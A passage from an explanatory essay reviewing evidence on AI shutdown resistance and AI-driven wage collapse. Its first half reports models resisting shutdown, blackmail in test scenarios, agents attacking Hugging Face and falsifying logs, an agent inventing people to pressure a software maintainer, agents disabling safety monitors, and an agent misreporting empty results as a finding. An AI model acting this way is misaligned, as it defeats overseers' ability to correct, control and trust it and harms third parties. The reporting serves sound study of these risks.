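OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with the last three versions, in tests of 500 trials. A model with a strong wish to survive should have resisted when threatened with being wiped, but the threat made no difference. When Gemini was warned but didn't comply, its written reasoning mentioned needing to finish the task or save its progress. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were trying to do what they took to be their main job. The researchers don't claim that their wording would work everywhere,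 and they accept that the models could have a mild preference for survival that this test didn't reveal.

A commenter doubted that the original instructions had been so unclear, arguing that if someone tells you to let them take your pen during a maths quiz, you don't try to hide it. One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison, because if a voice there announces that taking the key to the next door will end the game early, you may well assume that the announcement is part of the puzzle. Gemini often seems to have reasoned this way. In trials without a warning, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was the real challenge in a third of the cases where it failed to comply. With a warning, it failed to comply much less often, but it raised this possibility in 89 per cent of those cases.

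The two teams disagree less than this exchange suggests. A Palisade researcher has said that both teams attribute the resistance largely to something like a drive to complete tasks, rather than a general wish to survive.

This is compatible with the obstacle argument, which doesn't depend on an AI valuing survival for its own sake. Bostrom's pi calculator would resist shutdown only because it can't calculate decimals when it is off. But the DeepMind results count against the premise that nothing else outweighs the gain, because in these models a clear instruction to allow shutdown outweighed the task. Thorstad adds that nobody would have been harmed if the model in Palisade's test had kept running. A model that continues with its maths might still stop if continuing would cause a catastrophe.

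### Newer models and more ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models in less dramatic circumstances. They took recordings of AI agents working on computer tasks, inserted a request to stop, and observed what the tested model did next. The requests took six forms, including a plain order to stop, news of an emergency elsewhere in the company, and a warning that the budget was nearly spent. The model could check a digital signature to see whether its trusted operator had sent the request.

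In 63,000 tests, models failed to comply on average 0.8 per cent of the time on software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4 per cent in recordings of real developers' work. Rates varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 27B, which anyone can download, failed to comply in 11.7 per cent of the Terminal-Bench tests.

Biyani and colleagues also ran smaller tests without the signature. In some, they planted the request in a file the model was reading for its task, where obeying it would be a mistake. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench tasks.

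| Model | Failed to stop when it could check the sender | Failed to stop when it could not | Wrongly obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

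Some of what looks like resistance may be sensible caution, since a stranger could easily sabotage a model that stops for anyone. Anthropic's Fable 5 often carried on when it couldn't tell who was asking, but it stopped when it could tell, and a planted request hardly ever fooled it. Caution probably doesn't explain everything, though. In about three-quarters of the failures to stop for an unsigned request, the model kept working without refusing or asking for a delay.

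In the recordings of real work, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 postponed one genuine shutdown because its work was "complete and unsubmitted". Some of these failures are less serious than they sound, since the model agreed to stop but chose the response for postponing in almost a fifth of the cases with a stated reason.

The most common explanations were that the request looked suspicious, that the task came first, or that the work was nearly finished. A wish to survive was not among the main categories, although between 8 and 17 per cent of the failures fell into a residual category. Models resisted least when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task, as you would expect if they were trying to finish it. But that message also did not mention terminating the model, so the result is weak evidence against a survival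 motive.

In October 2026, the Chinese safety organisation Fangcun AI repeated the maths test on a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The model disabled the shutdown mechanism in 39 per cent of trials when researchers gave it only a warning, and in 2.56 per cent when they explicitly told it to allow shutdown, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania*. Clear instructions still make a large difference in newer models, but they don't always eliminate resistance.

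### Contrived scenarios and models that notice

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, a group at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already warned against reading too much into such tests (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded his sessions with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

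Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on AI scheming, including missing control conditions and language that assumes models have beliefs and desires. They note that the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways to meet the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They also argue that shutdown tests mostly show what happens when instructions conflict. A model told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better might also waver, but that would not be evidence of an existential risk. A model that blackmails someone in a story may be like an actor playing a gangster, whose performance is little evidence of how the actor behaves at home.

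Their objection is strongest against anyone who treats a 96 per cent blackmail rate as a forecast for real offices. The comparison with desserts is less convincing. Conflicting instructions may explain why a model wavers, but some ways of resolving the conflict are still more harmful than others. Employers often give conflicting instructions, and they need to know that a model won't respond with blackmail. A model that can play a gangster in a simulation could also do real damage if someone connected it to real email while it was still playing the part.

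More recently, models have begun to recognise the tests. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail evaluation, and credits improved training. But according to the Haiku 4.5 documentation, quoted by Willison, the model often remarked that it was being tested in the blackmail, murder and framing scenarios, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent what it would do in a real emergency. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, also found that scenarios of this kind no longer left room to measure improvement.

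Recognising a test could make a model behave better or worse. Gemini resisted shutdown partly because it suspected a puzzle. In the robot simulation, by contrast, GPT-5.6 shot the man with the bat in seven of ten runs when its instructions mentioned only the delivery, but in one of ten when they stated that everything was simulated. With only ten runs of each version, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that a good score may not mean much if the model suspects it is being tested.

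Anthropic has since published a follow-up that used a broader range of simulated workplaces. In it, some agents altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person who was acting on their behalf. These failures are less extreme than murder, but they are closer to what agents could do in an ordinary job.

### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. The fullest independent account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR, working with a Redwood Research employee. METR found that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them went on to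 attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The agents were trying to get a passing score on their tasks. They had already worked out how to produce the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would check their method. METR concluded that the agents apparently attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Hugging Face was no threat to them but held information they thought they could use, so the incident bears on the part of the obstacle argument that concerns resources. It also bears on whether an AI's goal outweighs its reasons for restraint, because agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious, according to an extract in *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a LessWrong discussion of the findings.

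The agents' conduct doesn't look much like self-preservation. Some took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, to gather information for the others. A few of these may have risked little, since they believed they had already ruined their chances of success. METR also found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. This modestly supports the idea that AIs no cleverer than people could become powerful by cooperating in large numbers.

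Some agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR assessed contained small falsifications. These made it harder for people to oversee the agents, but the purpose was again to pass the test. The falsification became less common as the agents' runs ended.

METR's conclusions about motive rest mainly on the agents' messages and written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that drove their behaviour. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions.

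The second incident came to light on 28 July, when AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. The institute had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of those runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

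In the most serious case, Mythos 5 was trying to add harmful code to a public software project, and the obstacle was a human maintainer whose approval it needed. The agent invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI thinks the agent was trying to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, but its instructions didn't forbid deception, and AISI had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. This error can't fully explain the behaviour, because the agent did the same in other runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. AISI is unsure how far the agent understood that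 the people were real.

Part of Summerfield and colleagues' objection doesn't apply to these incidents, because nobody had written a story designed to leave blackmail as the only way out, and the agents deceived or attacked real targets. But both incidents began in hacking tests, where the agents were told to break into systems, so they are a poor guide to how often agents would behave this way in other work. The incidents also show the limits of agents' present ability, since a cautious volunteer or employee stopped the worst of AISI's cases.

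Other incidents are harder to interpret. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, as The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened systems for detecting misbehaviour. The company had no satisfying explanation, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* (2026).

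### Survival for its own sake, and lasting power

The results of one version of Anthropic's blackmail test are harder to explain by a drive to finish tasks. The researchers gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the model replacing them had exactly the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others doubted that the new model would be the same, or reasoned that removing them must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up. This is some evidence that models can act to preserve themselves without a task to protect, but it comes from the same contrived scenario.

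Valuing survival also doesn't have to lead to resistance. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models to treat their continued operation as worth preserving, then testing them in 36 simulated scenarios. The models argued against shutdown, saying it would destroy knowledge, working relationships and unfinished work. One conversation that scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation contained plenty of argument but no refusal or deception.

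A better test would separate a model's concern for its own survival from both blackmail and unfinished work. *Existential Indifference* describes one that Migliarini and colleagues proposed in 2026. A model judges the same software upgrade twice, once as the system in use and once as its possible replacement. If it invents objections to the upgrade only when it would be replaced, it is probably biased towards its own survival.

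Models may also protect other AIs. AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), which relays a report in the German newspaper Bild, describes an experiment at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford. Agents whose job was to supervise another system, and shut it down if necessary, tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3 per cent of cases. Some gave ethical reasons, and one compared the loss of the other system's memory to killing. If that result holds up, a model could resist human control even if it had no concern for its own future.

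None of these tests or incidents gives clear evidence of an AI that wants lasting power over people. Researchers disagree about how reassuring that is. In the discussion of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results, one of the DeepMind researchers distinguished a model that resists shutdown to finish its current task from one that tries to preserve itself whatever it is doing. A commenter replied that the difference hardly matters, because an AI that concludes anew in each task that survival and resources would help will behave much like one that always wanted them.

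The researcher answered that if people can set a model's goal for each task, they can also set limits that take priority over the goal. The DeepMind test supports this for shutdown, since the models always complied once their instructions gave shutdown priority and told them to keep requesting the next task. The Hugging Face attack is a reason not to rely on such limits, because the agents knew they were exceeding their task and went ahead. The commenter also expected training on longer tasks to strengthen this kind of reasoning. A model that resists interruption only until its task is done is a limited danger when the task takes an hour, but if the task is to run a company for twenty years, the model would have a reason to keep people from interfering for all twenty years.

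## When competition from AI would push wages below the cost of living

AI systems that obeyed every order could still leave people much worse off by doing paid work more cheaply than people can. For two centuries machines have taken over one task after another while average wages rose, so anyone making the redundancy argument has to explain why AI would be different. The strongest form of the argument is that pay would fall below a subsistence wage, the lowest wage on which a worker can stay alive. Economists often reply, correctly, that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, but the work in which they have it can still pay very badly.

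### A trade that helps both sides

Suppose a machine can cook 20 meals or draw up 60 designs in an hour, while a person can cook one meal or draw up one design. The machine is better at both. But cooking a meal takes the machine as long as drawing up three designs, while it takes the person only as long as drawing up one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in cooking.

Now suppose the machine's owner offers the person two designs for a meal. The owner saves a design, because the machine could make three in the time it takes to cook a meal. The person gets two designs for an hour's work instead of one. Both would still gain if the machine became ten times faster at everything, because cooking a meal would still take it as long as making three designs.

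But the owner will never pay more than three designs for a meal, because the machine can cook one for that. If a day's rent and ingredients cost 40 designs, someone who works for ten hours earns at most 30, which isn't enough to live on. The theorem guarantees that trading is better than working alone, but even working alone takes land, fuel and ingredients, which the person may not have. Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy enough food.

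### The ceiling on wages

An employer who can hire a machine will not pay a person more than the machine would cost for the same work. Where AI is a full substitute for people, this sets a ceiling:

**highest hourly wage = price of an hour of computing × computing hours needed for one hour of human work**

If a machine costs $2 an hour and does twenty hours of human work in that time, a person competing with it could earn at most ten cents an hour. For physical work, the machine's price has to include a robot and its repairs.

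People might be able to survive on ten cents an hour, because machines would also make many goods cheaper. Suppose that before AI everyone earns $20 an hour, and that a person's daily needs take two hours of labour and $10 worth of land and energy. Those needs cost $50 a day, and a worker earns $160 in eight hours. If the wage falls to ten cents, the labour costs 20 cents and the worker earns 80 cents in eight hours. The worker can then afford to live only if the land and energy cost no more than 60 cents.

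Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, proves a more general version of this for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all valuable work with enough computing. Suppose some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things for one another as before. They could earn their old wages there, so in a competitive economy total wages outside the zone cannot be lower than they were before AGI. But Restrepo assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. He acknowledges that the proof fails if the zone also needs land or energy, because its members would have to outbid the AI economy for them. He thinks this could reduce wages only to a limited extent, partly because AGI would help to expand the supply of both.

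### Wages before machines can do everything

Wages could collapse while some tasks still needed people. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a limit that rises over time. New occupations are also open to automation in this model, because they recombine old tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, combines reading, judging and rewriting.

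The tasks depend on one another, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. At first, automation raises wages, because plentiful capital takes over some tasks and people can concentrate on those in short supply. Later it lowers them, because too many people are competing to do the few tasks that remain. Labour loses its scarcity value once

**share of tasks that machines can do ≥ K/(K + L)**

where K and L are the amounts of capital and labour, measured by how much work each could do. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the threshold is 10/11, or 91 per cent. In one example with that ratio, wages grow until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent. When they reach the bottom, people are still the only ones who can do the last 9 per cent.

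More capital raises the threshold, so wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate several outcomes. If machines take over about 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year and never finish, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages rise too. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before then. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but by about year nine there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

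In this model, a collapse means that a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital. The paper's starting values imply a wage of about 1.4, which falls to 0.5. A cut of nearly two-thirds would ruin many households in a rich country, but the average worker there could probably still buy food. The simulations include no subsistence level, so they do not show wages falling below the cost of living.

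The outlook is worse if production also needs something nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh give such a resource a 10 per cent share of output, wages peak after about ten years even in the scenario where automation is slow and never finishes. The eventual wage in their equations is then 0.14 instead of 0.5. Automated research, by contrast, could raise wages again through rapid invention, even after machines could do everything. The paper does not combine the two effects, although it describes both as likely.

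### Whether scarce computing would keep wages high

The ten-cent ceiling assumes that a machine costs only $2 an hour. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) argues that it might cost far more, because computing power is limited and people will want it for many things. In Smith's example, an AI that sees a patient for an hour produces $1,000 of value, while a human doctor produces only $200. But the same computing power would produce $2,000 if the AI did electrical engineering, so it makes sense to leave the patient to the human. If a machine that does twenty human hours of work in an hour rents for $2,000 an hour, the ceiling on human wages rises to $100 an hour.

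Technologists often tell Smith that computing will become too cheap for this to matter. He replies that a richer society will always find more valuable uses for AI, so its opportunity cost will rise without limit. But the total value of computing can grow while the price per hour falls. In Restrepo's basic model, the price falls as computing accumulates, then settles above zero. This supports Smith's claim that AI never becomes free to use, but not his claim that its opportunity cost keeps rising. Korinek and Suh likewise find that computing may earn very high returns after a sudden advance, but only until firms have built enough of it.

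The blog post *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* argues, in reply to Smith, that the theory of comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that break down with strong AI. A fixed supply of machines would be one such assumption, because people have a reason to build more machines as long as each new one earns more than it costs. Smith's best evidence that supply will stay limited is that the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that something other than energy limits chip production. That limit could keep computing scarce for years, but the evidence does not show that it is permanent.

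Smith recognises that if energy becomes the only limit, people and AI would compete for the same resource, and it could be profitable to let people starve to run more AI. He points out that farm businesses already use most of the water in the Colorado River, sometimes leaving nearby households short. When he reposted the essay two years later, he described it as a case for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

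### Jobs that last and wages that do not grow

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. The economy can grow without more supplementary work, which might include hospitality, design, customer support and academic economics. In his account, AI eventually takes over all the bottlenecks, though people may still work alongside it. Comparative advantage doesn't reserve any bottleneck for people, because the human workforce would be too small to keep up with the rest of the economy.

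People may keep some supplementary work for ever. Fortune (2026) reported this as a finding that most jobs aren't important enough to automate. In Restrepo's explanation, people keep these jobs because so many workers are available that their wages are lower than the cost of the computing needed to replace them. If their pay rose above that cost, machines would take over the work.

Workers' share of total income shrinks even if nobody's wage falls. Suppose all human skill is worth one unit of computing. If machines supply another unit, workers get at most half of all income, and if machines supply 99 units, workers get at most 1 per cent. Restrepo therefore expects the labour share to approach zero while output grows as fast as computing does. If AI also does scientific research, his equations imply that wages grow with technology, though still more slowly than output.

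His result about total wages does not guarantee each worker's pay. If computing is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, the pay of workers with a particular skill can drop suddenly when machines learn the last task that only those workers could do.

### Why land could pull wages below subsistence

Barnett's argument starts with a standard production function:

**Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ**

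Y is output, A the level of technology, L labour, K capital and W land. The exponents add up to 1. AGI can replace workers, so deploying it adds to L, but nobody can add to W.

Suppose c is 0.1. Doubling labour and capital together multiplies output by about 1.87, so output per worker falls by about 7 per cent, and wages fall with it. Ten doublings would halve wages. Technological progress can offset the loss if it raises output by a little over 7 per cent during each doubling. Barnett thinks it could do so for many years, even after AGI is widespread, but not for ever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

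Before the Industrial Revolution, growing populations pushed wages down to subsistence, but no lower for long, because starvation reduced the number of workers. AI removes that floor, because owners would keep adding AI workers as long as the work paid for the energy to run them, even if the same pay could not feed a person. The machines could also take up land that would otherwise grow food, making food more expensive.

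Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The model doesn't produce these odds, and we can't infer anything about this century from a limit on technology that might be thousands of years away. For wages to fall that soon, AI would have to bring the economy close to its physical limits very quickly, or grow faster than the buildings and equipment that workers need. Barnett gives some support for the second possibility by noting that the world's computing power has doubled every few years, whereas doubling the American rail network would be an enormous project.

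He is more optimistic about living standards than about wages, because people might have other income. The models also differ in their predictions for wages, workers' share of income and total output.

| Model | Wages | Labour share | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, some tasks always left for people | Rise | Falls a little | Grows about 2% a year |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation in 5 or 20 years | Collapse, then stay flat | Approaches zero | Eventually grows 18% a year |
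| Korinek and Suh, burst of automation | Collapse, then recover | Falls sharply, then recovers | Keeps growing |
| Korinek and Suh, with a fixed resource | Peak, then fall | Falls | Eventually stagnates |
| Restrepo | Capped by the cost of computing | Approaches zero | Grows as fast as computing |
| Barnett | May rise for years, then fall below subsistence | Falls as AI workers multiply | Grows until technology and resources reach their limits |
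| Smith | Could stay high if computing is scarce | Could fall if AI's owners gain most | Could grow very fast |

### Work that customers want people to do

Customers might pay for human work even when a machine could do it as well. Smith imagines a society with an average income of $10 million, where people would happily pay $300 for a haircut. If a machine gave an equally good haircut for less, they would have no need to pay that much unless they wanted a human barber.

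Even a weak preference of this kind could keep average wages high. Suppose the economy produces 100 units today and workers receive 60 of them. If output grows a hundredfold and people spend 2 per cent of it on human-made services, workers receive 200 units. Their share has fallen from 60 to 2 per cent, but total wages have more than tripled. This works only if spending on these services grows with income. If everyone wanted only one human haircut a month, a hundredfold rise in output would raise barbers' wages much less.

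Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing after full automation became possible. A government could also slow automation down. In one of their simulations, the government starts doing this in year 14 and wages keep rising, but the economy eventually produces only a small fraction of what it could have.

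These jobs might not last. If machines became much fairer judges than people, it would be hard to justify letting humans judge defendants, and a good enough robot priest might pass for a person. Restrepo goes further and assumes that enough computing can make up for any lack of human touch. He asks whether you would still insist on a human therapist if you could have an AI that matched the best in the world, knew you perfectly and never got tired.

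That is persuasive where people mainly want a result, such as a cure. It is weaker for a wedding speech or a football match, where people also want a human to do it. Restrepo's prediction that the labour share approaches zero depends on this assumption, which rules out any work that customers would never accept from a machine.

### What happened to working horses

Leontief's comparison between workers and horses is a useful test of these ideas, because horses did lose nearly all their work. The 1900 census counted 21.2 million horses in the United States, 13 per cent of them away from farms and ranges (Roberts, *Appendix IV Number And Value Of Horses*). In the table below, the farm figures for 1920 and 1940 come from *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), and those for later years come from the agricultural censuses in USDA's *Horses and Mules*.

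| Year | Horses and mules on American farms |
|---|---|
| 1920 | Almost 26 million |
| 1940 | 14.5 million |
| 1945 | 11.6 million |
| 1950 | 7.6 million |
| 1954 | 4.1 million |
| 1959 | 2.9 million |

The number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954, according to Southeast AgNet (2026). Csorba cites a study of the South in 1943, which found that replacing mules with a tractor could halve the operating expenses per acre for some jobs. Horses and mules lasted longest on small cotton and tobacco farms whose owners could not afford a tractor. By 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still worked their animals used them fewer than ten days a year. The animals still had a comparative advantage in light, occasional jobs, but on most farms those jobs no longer justified keeping them.

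Slaughter explains only part of the decline. In 1940, the number of horses and mules killed for animal food in federally inspected plants equalled 6 per cent of that year's fall in the number on farms, which suggests that most of the early decline came from farmers not replacing animals that died. By 1956 the figure was 49 per cent, and most of the meat went to dogs and cats. The total number of horses, mules and donkeys was lowest in the 1970s and then slowly recovered, according to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*. Presumably it recovered because people wanted horses for riding and company, which tractors could not provide.

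The analogy with horses is strongest on the cost of upkeep. Smith notes that food for horses became cheaper, but stables took up valuable city land and looking after the animals took people's time. Once engines made better use of that land and time, horses were not worth keeping. People also need land and energy, and their work might one day not earn enough to pay for what they need.

People differ from horses in other respects. Unlike horses, they can own land and machines and live off the proceeds, but someone who owns neither and cannot find paid work is in much the same position as a horse. People can also vote, and Leontief himself thought votes would have made a great difference to horses. Farmers' decisions about breeding have no human equivalent, so if wages fell, the population would not shrink in step with demand for people's work, and more people would need some other way to live.

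Businesses could replace all their workers and still have customers, because they can sell to anyone with an income, including the owners of machines. In Korinek and Suh's simulations of full automation, output keeps growing while wages become a negligible part of it. This weakens the argument, which some people make, that workers can't all be replaced because, unlike horses, they are also consumers. Being consumers protects people better if they prefer to buy from one another, or if they have an income that does not come from work.

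### When people could not live on their wages

Wages would fall below subsistence for most people if four conditions held together:

1. Machines can do nearly all work, including physical work.
2. Computers and robots are cheap to multiply.
3. Customers have no lasting demand for human-made services that grows with their income.
4. Land and energy become more expensive compared with human labour.

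Machines that could do only office work would not meet the first condition. Plumbers and nurses might earn more for a while, but former office workers would compete for their jobs, and wages could still fall sharply, as they do in Korinek and Suh's model when people crowd into the last few tasks left to them. The second condition would fail if chips or robots stayed hard to make, which Smith thinks may happen with chips. Their rental price would stay high, which would keep the ceiling on wages high.

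The fourth condition can be met even if the price of land and energy doesn't rise in dollars. In the example with the ten-cent wage, that price stayed at $10 a day, but workers could not live on their pay because their wages had fallen two-hundredfold. Laws that reserved land and energy for people could prevent this even if the other three conditions held.

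## How far AI has replaced human work by late 2026

The redundancy argument assumes that AI does the work people used to do for employers and others, and does it more cheaply. In late 2026 there is good evidence of this for some tasks, but much less for whole jobs.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do the kind of work that clients buy. It consists of 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the professionals' median time was 11.5 hours and the median cost was $200. The averages were 28.9 hours and $633 because some projects were much larger. An AI agent receives the brief and the client's files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent's work passes if a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good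 as the professional's.

When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 succeeded on 8.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 6.3 per cent.

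Some of the improvement may come from changes to the test. The first agents could spend up to $30 on each project. The limit later rose to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. A real client could use the same setup, so the new score is a fair measure of what AI can do, but the models themselves may have improved less than the scores.

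The budget also matters for whether AI is cheaper than hiring a professional. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on every project, then at a pass rate of 15.8 per cent each acceptable result would take about $950 of computing, more than the average professional's price. This is a worst case, because most attempts should finish below the limit and a client would soon learn which projects to give to an AI. But even when each attempt is cheap, the total cost of getting an acceptable result can be high, especially if someone has to pay a person to check which results are acceptable.

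So far, a person still has to find these flaws. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times as much as human evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this, and today's agents are still weak at operating such software.

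AI does no worse on the projects that took people longer. Current models take minutes to finish some digital art and coding tasks that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music that a skilled professional transcribes quickly. So a job that mixes many kinds of task probably includes some that AI can't do.

### From tasks to jobs

The Remote Labor Index leaves out physical work, work with clients, and projects whose success takes a long time to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that even high scores on this test and two similar ones would not imply that AI could fully automate a digital profession, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks the newest models are almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but notes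 that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* how the research organisation Epoch AI tried to get closer to a real job by testing models on its own work. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

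The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it. The score also doesn't mean that AI is 65 per cent of the way to doing the job, since the models may have met the easier criteria. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22 per cent of its runs returned nothing. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was studying.

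Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work. In November 2026, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

AI's ability seems to be rising gradually across many tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found broad, continuous improvement and little evidence of sudden jumps in narrow areas. Gradual progress could give people time to adapt, but employers could still hand over many tasks within a short time. They hand over a task only when AI's work is good enough to use, as Epoch did with its charts,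 and many tasks could approach that standard together.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence on employment comes from the payroll company ADP's records, which cover millions of American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed these records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* and found no sign of widespread job losses up to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19 per cent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

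About half of the 19 per cent gap consists of lost jobs, and the rest is growth that did not happen. The summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that young workers' employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and grew by about 10 per cent in less exposed ones. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, 100 jobs would have become 110 instead of 89, which is 19 per cent lower.

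Several details fit the idea that AI is replacing people. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025 and has continued to widen. Most of the decline is in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is stable or growing where they use it to support their own work. Young workers have lost the most ground in jobs that depend on textbook knowledge. Employers have mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and there is little sign yet of lower base pay.

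Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it is larger in their data than in national surveys, and some of the differences between occupations began before people used generative AI widely. Estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring still show a gap in the same direction, but they depend more on the choice of statistical method.

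The main rival explanation is remote work. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist David Deming says that junior hiring seems to have started falling about six months before ChatGPT's release. The article also reports an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely. Presumably newcomers are harder to train from a distance. Unemployment among young graduates rose as remote jobs spread, and the bank found that AI did not explain the rise.

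Timing is the strongest point in favour of this explanation. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* notes that recent graduates had been losing ground for years, and that just 3.7 per cent of firms told the Census Bureau they used AI in September 2023. With so few firms using it, AI is unlikely to have caused much of the early decline.

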